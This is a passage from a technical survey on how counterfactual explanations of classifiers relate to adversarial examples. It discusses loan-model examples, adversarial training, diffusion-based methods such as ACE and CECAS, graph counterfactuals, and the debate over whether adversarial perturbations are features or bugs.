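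Images pose another difficulty. If the true label of a digit is what the writer meant, every pixel is an effect of the label, and even redrawing a 6 as a perfect 5 changes only effects. If the true label is what readers see, the pixels are causes of the label. Freiesleben says that causal models may be unsuitable for pixels and suggests describing images in terms of objects instead. He also thinks that partial causal knowledge will often be enough to show that a change of decision was unjustified, which seems realistic for loan forms.

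### Does explaining a model help people deceive it?

If the easiest change that would alter the model's decision is to a telephone entry, telling applicants about it gives them a way to game the model. Freiesleben cites Sokol and Flach, who argued in 2019 that counterfactual explanations can disclose too much about a model and so help people deceive it. In the simulations of programming applicants, every recommended change was a form of gaming, which gives some idea of the risk. The simulations don't show how many real applicants would follow such advice, or how many would have found the trick without it.

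*Strategic Classification* notes that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping classifiers secret, particularly in credit scoring. Secrecy is an imperfect defence, because people can share tips or try different applications and compare the answers. The paper proposes designing classifiers that stay accurate when people know how they work and respond to them. In its experiments on real data, such classifiers beat standard ones even when people gamed only a little.

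Secrecy also protects bad models. An applicant can't object to the bank favouring people with landlines unless she knows that having one would have secured her the loan. Improvement-focused advice would mention only her debts, so she wouldn't find out. König and colleagues (2022) recognise this problem. They imagine someone barred from an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid, and recommend showing such people other explanations that reveal what the model relied on.

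The bank could also stop using the landline entry and publish its whole rule. It would then approve exactly the applicants without debts, which would lower the share of correct decisions from 68.5% to 65%. It would also reject everyone who has debts and a landline, although 57% of them would have repaid.

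## Can adversarial examples be turned into usable explanations?

An attack on an image classifier usually finds noise that changes the output but means nothing to a viewer. Researchers have tried two ways to make the same search produce an image that people can interpret. One is to train the classifier so that faint noise no longer affects it, which forces an attack to make changes that people can recognise. The other is to leave the classifier unchanged and pass the attack through an image generator that removes the noise.

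### Training on attacks

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst version of each training example that an attacker could make. For a model f with parameters θ, the objective is

minimise over θ the sum of max loss(f(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker picks the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed input, which keeps its original label y. No formula gives the worst perturbation for a neural network, so training approximates it with an attack such as PGD.

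If no feature may change by more than ε, the worst perturbation for a linear model moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The two loan models discussed earlier read annual salary s and annualised monthly pay t. Model A scores (s + t)/2 − 30, and model B adds 10(s − t) to that score, a term that is zero for every real applicant. Suppose a reliable borrower has s = t = 33 and an attacker can change each figure by up to 0.5, or €500.

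| Model | Sum of absolute weights | Normal score | Score after the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 20 | 3 | −7 |

Ordinary training gives no reason to prefer either model, because they agree on all real applicants. Adversarial training favours A, because B rejects the perturbed borrower. A is also the model whose nearest approved form describes a raise that an employer could pay.

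Something similar should happen with images. Suppose a background pixel has an average brightness of 0.52 in pictures of one digit and 0.48 in pictures of another. An ordinary network can add up many such faint differences, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can reverse all of them. If a pixel on a pen stroke is 0.9 in one digit and 0.1 in the other, the same attack only brings the values to 0.6 and 0.4, and the network can still tell them apart. A network that resists the attack has to rely on pen strokes, so changing its output requires redrawing them. That takes a larger perturbation, and the result tends to look like the new digit.

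The argument covers only changes up to ε. Farther from the training data, the model may still assign some regions to a class for no sensible reason.

### Do robust models give more plausible counterfactuals?

The first evidence came from inspecting images visually. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) cites several papers that found recognisable changes in attacks on robust classifiers. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists 2019 work by Santurkar and colleagues among the early gradient-based methods for visual counterfactuals. In 2020, Augustin, Meinke and Hein found, judging by eye, that counterfactuals from robust models showed the features of the new class more clearly.

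Senthilkumar (2024) measured the effect in *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. The thesis carries less weight than a peer-reviewed paper, but it reports its set-up and results in full. Senthilkumar trained four small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and four on California Housing, a table of housing data with eight features. In each group, one network had ordinary training and the other three trained against PGD attacks with ε at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, respectively.

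The search favoured counterfactuals that were close to the original and faithful, which here means typical of the new class according to the network. Implausibility is the average distance from a counterfactual to its 100 nearest neighbours in the new class. Senthilkumar measured it first when the network gave the new class a probability above 0.5, and again when the gradient had nearly vanished or 1,000 steps had passed. The attack used to test accuracy had an ε of 0.2.

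| Data and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.05 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.4% | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Housing, ε = 0.05 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
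| Housing, ε = 0.1 | 81.0% | 57.2% | 1.22 | 2.88 |
| Housing, ε = 0.3 | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.20 | 2.76 |

The results on digit images support the theory. Even weak adversarial training lowered implausibility beyond the boundary by a third, and stronger training lowered it further. At the boundary, implausibility fell by only about 5%, which is unsurprising because an image there is by construction halfway between two classes.

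On the housing data, robust networks gave clearly more plausible counterfactuals at the boundary but less plausible ones beyond it. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the inputs the network scores as most typical of a class away from the real data. The boundary results matter more to someone who wants a different decision, since she only needs to cross the boundary. The strongest adversarial training also lowered accuracy on this dataset by almost nine percentage points.

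### Counterfactuals as training data

Altmeyer and colleagues go further and put counterfactuals into the training itself. Besides reusing the early steps of each search as adversarial examples, they train on the finished counterfactuals. The objective has four terms:

loss(x, y) + λ₁[E(x⁺, y⁺) − E(x′, y⁺)] + λ₂ loss(x_AE, y) + λ₃[E(x⁺, y⁺)² + E(x′, y⁺)²]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, x′ is a finished counterfactual, x⁺ is a real training example of the new class y⁺, and the energy E is minus the network's raw score for that class. If the network gives a real 8 a score of 5 and a scribbled counterfactual 8 a score of 6, the bracket is −5 − (−6) = 1, and training reduces it by raising the real 8's score and lowering the scribble's. Once the counterfactuals look like real 8s, these two effects roughly cancel. The third term is adversarial training on the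 early search steps x_AE, and the fourth keeps the scores from growing without limit.

The method can also protect a feature that people can't change, such as age. Before computing the second term, it copies the counterfactual's age into the real example, so a difference in age can't count as implausible. Altmeyer and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the data, that this makes a linear model less sensitive to age relative to other features.

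They tested the method on four synthetic datasets and five real ones, and compared it with ordinary training of the same kind of network. The table gives the results for the real data. "Distance" is the fall in the average distance from counterfactuals to real members of the new class, and "distribution" is the fall in a measure that compares the two groups as a whole. The cost column covers searches that could not change a protected feature, which was age for the tabular datasets and the top and bottom rows of pixels for MNIST. The last column gives the share of unrestricted searches that reached the new class.

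| Data | Implausibility, distance | Implausibility, distribution | Cost with protected features | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | no clear change | −34% | no clear change | 99% → 68% |
| California Housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | −50% | +18% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | 100% → 94% |
| MNIST | −6% | no clear change | +35% | 100% → 100% |

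Counterfactuals became more plausible on every real dataset by at least one measure. Networks trained with the method were also much more robust to attack than ordinarily trained ones, and accuracy on unaltered data fell substantially only for the Give Me Some Credit dataset. But ordinary training is a weak baseline, and the main results use the same search method, ECCCo, to train and test the networks, which may favour a network that has already learned from ECCCo's output.

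Altmeyer and colleagues also trained networks with only one of the two new terms. The adversarial term alone had mixed effects on plausibility overall, but it seemed to improve it considerably on the real-world tabular datasets. So the housing results in the Delft thesis don't show that robustness and plausibility conflict on tabular data in general.

### What robustness costs the applicant

If a model's decision about someone is robust to changes of size ε, no smaller change can reverse it, whether an attacker or the person herself makes the change. Suppose a bank rescales salaries of €0 to €200,000 to a range of 0 to 1, and its model is robust to changes of up to 0.1 in every feature. An applicant whose rejection is robust can't reverse it with a raise of less than €20,000, even if she also improves every other feature by less than 0.1.

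Whether this is a real loss depends on which changes it rules out. The shortest route to approval is 20 times longer under model A than under model B, but nobody could have followed B's route. Altmeyer and colleagues give a similar explanation for the larger changes needed on MNIST, where small adversarial changes fooled the ordinary network. On the credit card data, they attribute the increase to the new counterfactuals being more plausible.

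The change a person needs to make can also shrink if training shifts a model's weight onto features that people can change. Suppose x₁ is age in the earlier score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, where an applicant at (1, 1) is 3 points short. She can't change her age, so she has to raise x₂ by 0.75. If training changes the score to x₁ + 6x₂ − 10, she is still 3 points short but has to raise x₂ by only 0.5. This may partly explain why smaller changes were enough on California Housing. It fits Give Me Some Credit less well, because the network there became more sensitive to age, by a standard measure of how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

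The average costs also cover only searches that succeeded. On Adult and the credit card data, more than a quarter of searches failed after the new training, even with age protected. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more explanations, and that an explanation can have too high a cost to be useful. Both points are fair, but an applicant who gets no explanation is still worse off than the average suggests.

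### A readable explanation of another model

If a hospital uses an ordinary network but explains its decisions with counterfactuals from a robust copy, the explanations describe the copy, even if the pictures are clear. The ordinary and most robust housing networks differed in accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, so they must have disagreed on at least 8.6% of cases. In those cases, a counterfactual from the robust network would explain a decision that the ordinary network never made.

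The objection doesn't apply if the robust model is the one in use. Altmeyer and colleagues want this because they think responsibility for the quality of explanations should lie with the model. The robust model may be less accurate, however, and Jeanneret and colleagues point out that a loss of accuracy matters most in fields such as medicine.

A bank that can train its model to give actionable explanations can also choose which applicants will find them easier to act on. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that the bank could make decisions depend on features that disadvantaged groups find harder to change, such as education. Training the model not to rely on age may not remove age's influence, because other features can act as proxies for it.

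### Filtering the attack

ACE, a method from Jeanneret and colleagues, leaves the classifier unchanged. It runs an ordinary attack, usually PGD, but a diffusion model cleans each altered image before it goes to the classifier.

The cleaning starts by mixing the image x₀ with random noise:

x_t = √ᾱ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

The constant ᾱ controls how much of the image is kept. With ᾱ = 0.96, each pixel keeps 98% of its value and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps to produce a realistic image. An adversarial pattern that changes each pixel by 0.008 is 25 times fainter than the noise, so the diffusion model is unlikely to distinguish the pattern from the noise and removes both. A mouth with raised corners survives because it changes many neighbouring pixels by a large amount and resembles mouths in real photographs.

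Writing F for the cleaning, the attack looks for the image x′ that solves

minimise loss(F(x′), y′) + λ d(x′, x)

where y′ is the new class and d is the L1 or L2 distance. Faint static no longer lowers the loss, so the attack has to find a change that survives. For face images, Jeanneret and colleagues added only 5 of 50 possible steps of noise, since more would start to change the person, and ran the attack for 50 steps.

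Cleaning can also change details unrelated to the decision, such as a person's hair when the question is whether they are smiling. ACE therefore has a second stage that marks the areas where the altered image differs most from the original, keeps the original everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two. When ACE targeted the smile, the second stage reduced the number of facial attributes that changed from 3.5 to 2.9 on average, and the share of images that changed class stayed above 99%.

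ACE changed the classifier's output at least 95% of the time on faces and traffic scenes. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, the rate ranged from 47% for zebras and sorrel horses with the L1 distance to 97% for two breeds of cat with the L2 distance. Jeanneret and colleagues think the ImageNet classifier also relies on the background, so asking for an arbitrary new class may not make sense.

Their most convincing test used real people. Many of the counterfactuals that turned "young" into "old" had added a frown, so the researchers photographed someone without a frown and then with one, in the same setting. The classifier's answer changed from young to old. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of a smile. It did label a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up increased its confidence.

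These tests involved very few people, but they checked predictions about the classifier on photographs that no generator had altered. The classifier is wrong about the cheekbone photograph, so the photograph is also an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, apart from any limit on distance. The researchers found this realistic error by using a readable explanation.

### Attacks on the latent code

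Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, move the attack into the latent code z of a generator G. From the original image's code, the method repeats the step

z ← z + η ∇f(G(z))

until the classifier's score f reaches a target, where η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to z. The search has no distance term, so nobody has to choose its weight. If the score were linear in z, the path would lead straight to the nearest code that reaches the target. A real generator and classifier are curved, so the method relies on starting at the original image and stopping early, and closeness isn't guaranteed.

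On MNIST, Goldwasser and Hooker used codes of 64 numbers. In one example, the classifier had misread a 6 as a 0, and the path towards the right answer gradually lengthened the stroke at the top left. Other paths turned a 4 into a 9 by curling its left prong and a 0 into an 8 by squeezing its middle. They also used the generator StyleGAN3 to alter photographs of celebrities for classifiers of smiling, age, gender and attractiveness.

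Someone looking at two faces still has to work out what changed between them, so the researchers added a numerical description. For each labelled attribute, such as lipstick or glasses, a separate model estimates the probability that the attribute is present before and after the change. If the estimate for lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, lipstick gets a score of −0.7. Average scores over 100 faces summarise the classifier's behaviour.

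The description can only include attributes labelled in the dataset. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the hair became much shorter, but the scores didn't reflect this because the dataset has no label for hair length. Wavy hair appeared in other explanations, probably as the closest available substitute for hair length.

Goldwasser and Hooker also acknowledge that the generator limits the quality of their counterfactuals. For some photographs, encoding and decoding alone changed the person's profile, eyes or hair before the search began. They did not compare their method with a wide range of others because they prioritized ease of use over image quality.

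Some methods combine a generator with a robust model. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain any ImageNet classifier, including non-robust ones. They guided a diffusion model with the classifier and used a second, adversarially robust classifier to keep the search away from meaningless changes. This leaves the original classifier untouched, but the second classifier has some influence on which changes appear. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) try to avoid using a second classifier. They first locate the regions that matter to the original classifier, then combine a pruned version of that classifier's adversarial gradient with a diffusion model.

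### Should an explanation leave out spurious features?

When ACE made young women look old, it sometimes added dark patches to their chins. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* attributes this to a spurious correlation between beards and age among the men in the data. Its method, CECAS, is meant to prevent such changes.

CECAS starts from the features the classifier computes just before its final layer. An autoencoder splits these into a causal part, which is supposed to determine the true label, and a spurious part. A small extra classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious part, and the attack is penalized whenever a change to the image alters that prediction. As in ACE, a diffusion model cleans the images and blends the altered regions into the original.

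The paper compares the two methods on faces and ImageNet pairs. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, also rated the results from 1 to 10.

| Task | Output changed, ACE | Output changed, CECAS | Rating, ACE | Rating, CECAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 78% | 98% | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Young or old | 63% | 96% | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Sorrel or zebra | 77% | 93% | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Cougar or cheetah | 77% | 100% | 7.1 | 7.6 |
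| Persian or Egyptian cat | 80% | 83% | 6.9 | 7.6 |

CECAS did better throughout the table, though ACE got a slightly higher rating on traffic scenes. But ACE changed the classifier's output far less often here than Jeanneret and colleagues reported for the same kinds of face image, so some of the gap may come from how ACE was run for this comparison. The ImageNet percentages are all consistent with groups of 30 images, and if the groups were that size, the difference for cats is a single image. Ratings from GPT-4o can't show whether people learn anything about the classifier from the pictures.

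The theory behind the split also has a problem. The paper assumes that the spurious factors are independent of the causal factors, which determine the label. If this were strictly true, the spurious factors couldn't predict the label on their own, and the extra classifier would have nothing to learn. In practice, the classifier presumably learns from correlations that the assumption rules out, such as the one between beards and age.

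A more basic difficulty is that the classifier may actually use the spurious features. The paper accepts this possibility but argues that changing them rarely gives a meaningful or actionable explanation. As the researchers increased the penalty, the method changed the classifier's output less often, and they concluded that many of the earlier successes had depended on spurious shortcuts. If so, the classifier was using those shortcuts, and the penalty hid them. This may not matter to a person who wants to look younger, but it matters to an engineer who needs to know whether the classifier mistakes shadows for beards.

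### What the generator adds

Even without a causal penalty, a generator can produce explanations that change features the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a bank's model uses only annual salary and approves applicants when it is at least 30. A generator that has learned from real applicants always makes annual salary and annualised monthly pay equal. Starting from an applicant at 29, a search through the generator's codes returns a form with both figures at 30. The form is realistic and the bank would approve it, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use monthly pay.

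Many facial features occur together. If a classifier detects smiles only from the cheeks, a generator may still draw the whole smile, because its training images rarely show such cheeks without one. The viewer sees a sensible explanation and concludes that the classifier uses the mouth.

Undoing the changes one at a time would expose this, because the bank still approves when monthly pay goes back to 29. The same test would expose the unnecessary change of gender in Freiesleben's example. Jeanneret and colleagues did something similar when they photographed high cheekbones without a smile. The undone version will often look unrealistic, so the test gives up some of the realism the generator was meant to provide.

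A generator can also omit patterns that the classifier responds to. ACE deliberately removes the faint ones, which an unfiltered attack reveals. Bender and colleagues' tests of ACE on copies of a classifier also showed that a realistic change may still exploit accidental features of one network's weights.

Counterfactual training gives some indirect evidence. Altmeyer and colleagues tried it with REVISE, which searches through the codes of an autoencoder. Plausibility improved less than with ECCCo and was more likely to get worse. They argue that a network can't learn much from counterfactuals that depend largely on a second model. If so, a person probably can't learn much about the network from them either.

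### Adding edges to a graph

Attacks on graphs can suggest explanations that an ordinary counterfactual search can't find. *ATEX-CF* gives the example of Alice, who applies for a loan in a dataset that also records her social connections. Approval requires an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but exactly three connections, so the model rejects her. She needs one more connection, so a method that only deletes edges can't help and would move her further from approval.

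The difficulty is the number of possible additions, since Alice could in principle connect to anyone. *ATEX-CF* gets a shortlist from GOttack, an attack that looks for the nodes whose connection to the target is most likely to change the model's output. It adds the existing edges near the target as candidates for deletion, then searches the combined list. The objective is

minimise λ₁ × prediction loss + λ₂ × number of edits + λ₃ × implausibility

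where the prediction loss drops to zero once the output changes. Each candidate edge has a number between −1 and 1. Values above 0.5 add the edge, values below −0.5 delete it, and anything in between leaves it alone. A final step removes edits that turn out to be unnecessary.

The paper compares *ATEX-CF* with nine other methods on six datasets, using five measures, including how often the output changes, the number of edits, plausibility and running time. *ATEX-CF* had the best average rank, 2.4 against 4.7 for the next method, although it was among the slower ones. Its objective also includes plausibility, which gave it an advantage over pure attacks.

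A separate test measured how much adding edges contributes. On a citation network of scientific papers, with a budget of 20, the method changed the output in 70% of cases when adding an edge cost the same as deleting one. The rate fell to 42% when an addition cost 21, which exceeded the budget. The method averaged fewer than two edits in both settings.

Whether an added edge makes a usable explanation depends on the plausibility penalty. The paper says that a link to a billionaire would get Alice her loan but could be implausible, and that a link to a peer is better. However, part of the penalty favours the billionaire, because it divides each node's change in connections by one more than its original number of connections. Alice goes from three connections to four, which adds 1/4 in either case. A peer with three connections adds another 1/4, but a billionaire with 99 adds only 1/100.

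The rest of the penalty measures how much the edit changes how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. If none of Alice's friends know one another, a link to a friend of a friend creates a triangle and incurs a penalty, while a link to a stranger may not. Neither part of the penalty accounts for whether the two people could plausibly meet. To advise a real applicant, someone would have to restrict the shortlist to connections she could make. Even then, a new connection wouldn't necessarily make her more likely to repay.

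## What does a counterfactual that looks adversarial reveal about the model?

For an applicant earning €29,000 a year, the nearest form that loan model B approves has €52 more annual salary and about €4 less monthly pay. This odd counterfactual is true, since the model would approve that form, though most people would call it a failed explanation because she can't use it.

A search confined to realistic forms gives a more sensible answer, but the same one for model A, which just averages the two figures.

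| Search | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any form | €1,000 more a year, monthly pay to match | €52 more a year, €4 less a month |
| Realistic forms only | €1,000 more a year, monthly pay to match | €1,000 more a year, monthly pay to match |

All four answers are true, but nobody could tell from the realistic ones that model B overreacts when the two figures disagree. A clerk's mistake can therefore get a reliable customer rejected. If she earns €33,000 and the clerk enters her monthly pay as €42 too high, model B's score drops from 3 to −1.75, and the bank rejects her even though the error raised her recorded income. The more plausible counterfactual is less faithful here because it gives a less accurate picture of what the model does.

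The odd counterfactual shows that Model B is sensitive to a mismatch between the two figures, but not how the model tells good applicants from bad ones. It doesn't rely on mismatches for that, because the figures agree on a correctly completed form and the term that causes the trouble is then zero. Image networks may be different. If faint static changes a network's label from "dog" to "ostrich", the static may exploit a quirk that plays no part in how the network classifies ordinary photographs. Or it may contain patterns that the network relies on all the time, in which case any accurate explanation should include them.

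### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks do rely on such patterns. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f(x) useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative by changing each input slightly. For example, if the average is 0.4 and the attacker can shift f by 1, the average can fall to −0.6, and the feature then points to the wrong class. A feature that averages 0.9 and can be shifted by only 0.1 still averages at least 0.8 under attack. The landline in the loan example is roughly a non-robust feature, since it helps predict repayment but anyone can get one for €100.

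To test for such features in photographs, they trained an ordinary classifier and used it to build a new training set. They picked a new class for each photograph, perturbed the photograph slightly until the classifier gave it that class, and labeled it with that class. They picked the new class at random in one version and shifted every class by one in the other, so that birds were labeled "cat" and cats were labeled "deer". To a person, every label in the second version is wrong. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones.

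| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. In the next-class version, a classifier that learned from what people can see would do even worse, because it would call a real cat a deer. Apart from the perturbation, a picture of a bird labeled "cat" has little in common with real cats, so the perturbation must contain patterns that real cats also have.

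Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers use non-robust features and that attacks work by reversing them. If so, a counterfactual that looks like static can be an accurate explanation that people can't read. Ilyas and colleagues say that as long as models rely on these features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Methods that make an explanation look cleaner would then hide patterns that help the model predict.

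This is a little too strong, because an engineer can report in plain words that a network relied on a faint texture people can't see, and how much the texture mattered. That report is meaningful and faithful, even though the texture means nothing to anyone. The accuracy figures also don't measure how much the original classifier depended on hidden patterns when it could use visible ones too.

### Features or bugs?

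The online journal Distill published several replies, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Gabriel Goh pointed out that visible features can leak into the random version. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is uncorrelated with the label at first, but the attack always shifts it towards the label, which creates a small correlation. A classifier could learn to tell cats from dogs from this correlation alone. If every cat is instead labelled "dog", the feature is still 0.9 after the attack, so the classifier would learn to associate positive values with dogs, which is wrong for ordinary images. The lower figures from this version, 43.7% and 64.4%, are therefore the better evidence.

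Eric Wallace's reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggests that the second classifier may just be a distilled copy of the first, whose outputs supplied the labels. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the two have different architectures, so the second can't be reproducing the first one's weights. It may be reproducing the first one's features, but that is what they claim happens. The second classifier would do badly on real photographs if those features were useless for classifying them.

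The reply that matters most for explanations is by Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that fool one network and no others, by looking for an x′ close to x that solves

minimise loss(f(x′), t) + average of loss(fᵢ(x′), y)

where t is the target class, y is the original label, and the fᵢ are ten networks that differ from f only in their random starting weights. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other networks on the right one. He then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10 with these examples. In the table, "transfer" is how often an example also gets the target class from a newly trained network. The last two columns show how a network trained on the examples classified ordinary photographs.

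| Attack | Transfer | Answers with the true class | Answers with the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the attacked network about 99% of the time, but the new network trained on them learned nothing about the hidden patterns of real classes. It relied on what the images looked like and classified cats as deer. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs because they exploit an accident of one network rather than a pattern in the data.

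Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also report that networks in their next-class experiment relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary attacks support this under L2 but not under L∞, where the networks relied more on the visible patterns.

Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no hidden patterns to find. Every image is all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at 1, a simple rule can withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 images, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its prediction for almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data. A counterfactual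 from the overfitted network would be true, and a developer could learn from it that training had gone on too long, but nothing about how the network tells black from white.

### Which kind does a search find?

Nakkiran concludes that the search method determines whether an attack finds features or bugs, since ordinary attacks find features even though bugs are abundant. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that the size of the perturbation also matters. They trained four more copies of each attacked network and measured how far the copies' average output moved when an attack altered an image. They then divided this by the typical gap between real images of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the attack moved the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, while a result near 0 means that the attack found a bug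 specific to the attacked network.

When the attack could make only small changes, a sizeable share of its successes were bugs. Above a certain size limit, most used non-robust features. This is a problem for counterfactual explanations, which are supposed to be as close to the original input as possible. Crawford and colleagues limited the size of the changes and didn't search for the nearest input that changes the prediction, but their results suggest that such a search will often return a bug, even where a slightly larger change would have exposed a pattern the network relies on.

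Crawford and colleagues also found a simpler way to tell bugs from features. They randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered images, as they had the training images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their new class 95.1% of the time. Images made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and went back to the original class 85.7% of the time. The researchers caution that bugs and features probably lie on a spectrum, and that comparing copies of a model won't work where training runs give very different models.

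Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that even the transferable patterns should be called features. They trained networks on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using four methods: ordinary training with labels and three that use no labels. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned, as a percentage of its performance with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest result was 79% for robust features and 31% for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts that suit a particular way of learning.

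This is a good reason not to treat static as information about what cats look like, but a weaker reason to leave it out of an explanation. Someone who asks why this classifier labeled an image "cat" wants to know what this classifier used, including any shortcut that no other kind of network would use.

Li and colleagues also weakened another part of the original evidence. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training gave some robustness when the training set was limited to the patterns that a robust network uses. Li and colleagues found hardly any robustness when they used other learning methods. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features. Cleaning the data therefore does not yet produce a model whose counterfactuals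 people can read.

Two papers from 2025 trace adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features must share directions, so changing one affects the reading of others. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.1. If an attacker shifts each feature by only 0.05, so that all the shifts push the "dog" reading the same way, that reading moves by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

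*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) varied how rarely features occur, which changes how tightly a network packs them. Vulnerability to adversarial examples rose as the packing tightened, except for a sharp dip when the network stored features in opposite pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. The experiments used controlled settings, so they don't show how much of a large image classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition.

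If superposition is the cause, a counterfactual made of static shows how the network stores information, and the concepts it disturbs may have nothing to do with dogs. According to the second paper, such attacks transfer between networks because correlations in the data lead different networks to pack features in similar ways. An adversarial example that fools several networks may work because of this similarity, so transfer wouldn't prove that the example contains a useful pattern.

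### Reasons and counterexamples

Formal logic can describe more exactly what a counterfactual reveals about the model, whether or not it looks adversarial. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a prediction whatever the other features are. A counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction. The paper proves that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on the value of at least one feature. If some pair didn't, a single input could contain both sets of values, and the model would have to give it two different predictions.

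Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady job (a) and either owns a home (b) or has a guarantor (c). The rule is "a and (b or c)". Approval has two minimal reasons, {a, b} and {a, c}, and two minimal counterexamples, {not a} and {not b, not c}. The table shows where each reason conflicts with each counterexample.

| | {not a} | {not b, not c} |
|---|---|---|
| **{a, b}** | a | b |
| **{a, c}** | a | c |

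Either list can be worked out from the other. Each reason is formed by taking one item from each counterexample and reversing it. The first counterexample contains only not a, and the second contains not b and not c, so the reasons are {a, b} and {a, c}. The same method turns the reasons back into counterexamples. Taking a from both reasons gives {not a}, and taking b from one and c from the other gives {not b, not c}. The remaining choices, such as {not a, not c}, aren't minimal because they contain {not a}.

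Ignatiev and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that doesn't need either list in advance. It proposes a reason, and a solver looks for an input that meets the reason but gets a different prediction. If the solver finds one, the algorithm reduces it to a minimal counterexample and proposes a new reason that clashes with every counterexample found so far. For the bank's rule, the algorithm might propose {b}, find a jobless homeowner, reduce that input to the counterexample {not a}, and then propose {a, b}.

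The paper defines an adversarial example as the nearest input with a different prediction. This definition doesn't mention the true label, so it also covers ordinary counterfactual explanations. To find an adversarial example for a particular person, the method takes the counterexample closest to her and leaves her other features unchanged. For a rejected homeowner with no job and no guarantor, the smallest change that reverses the prediction is getting a job.

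The same reasoning works for a single picture. A sufficient reason for the output "dog" is a set of pixels whose values guarantee that output. An attack that changes the output must therefore change at least one pixel in every sufficient reason. When Su and colleagues moved a picture of a dog into another class by changing one pixel, that pixel belonged to every sufficient reason for the original output. An explanation that mentions only ears and a tail may be easier to accept, but it is incomplete without that pixel.

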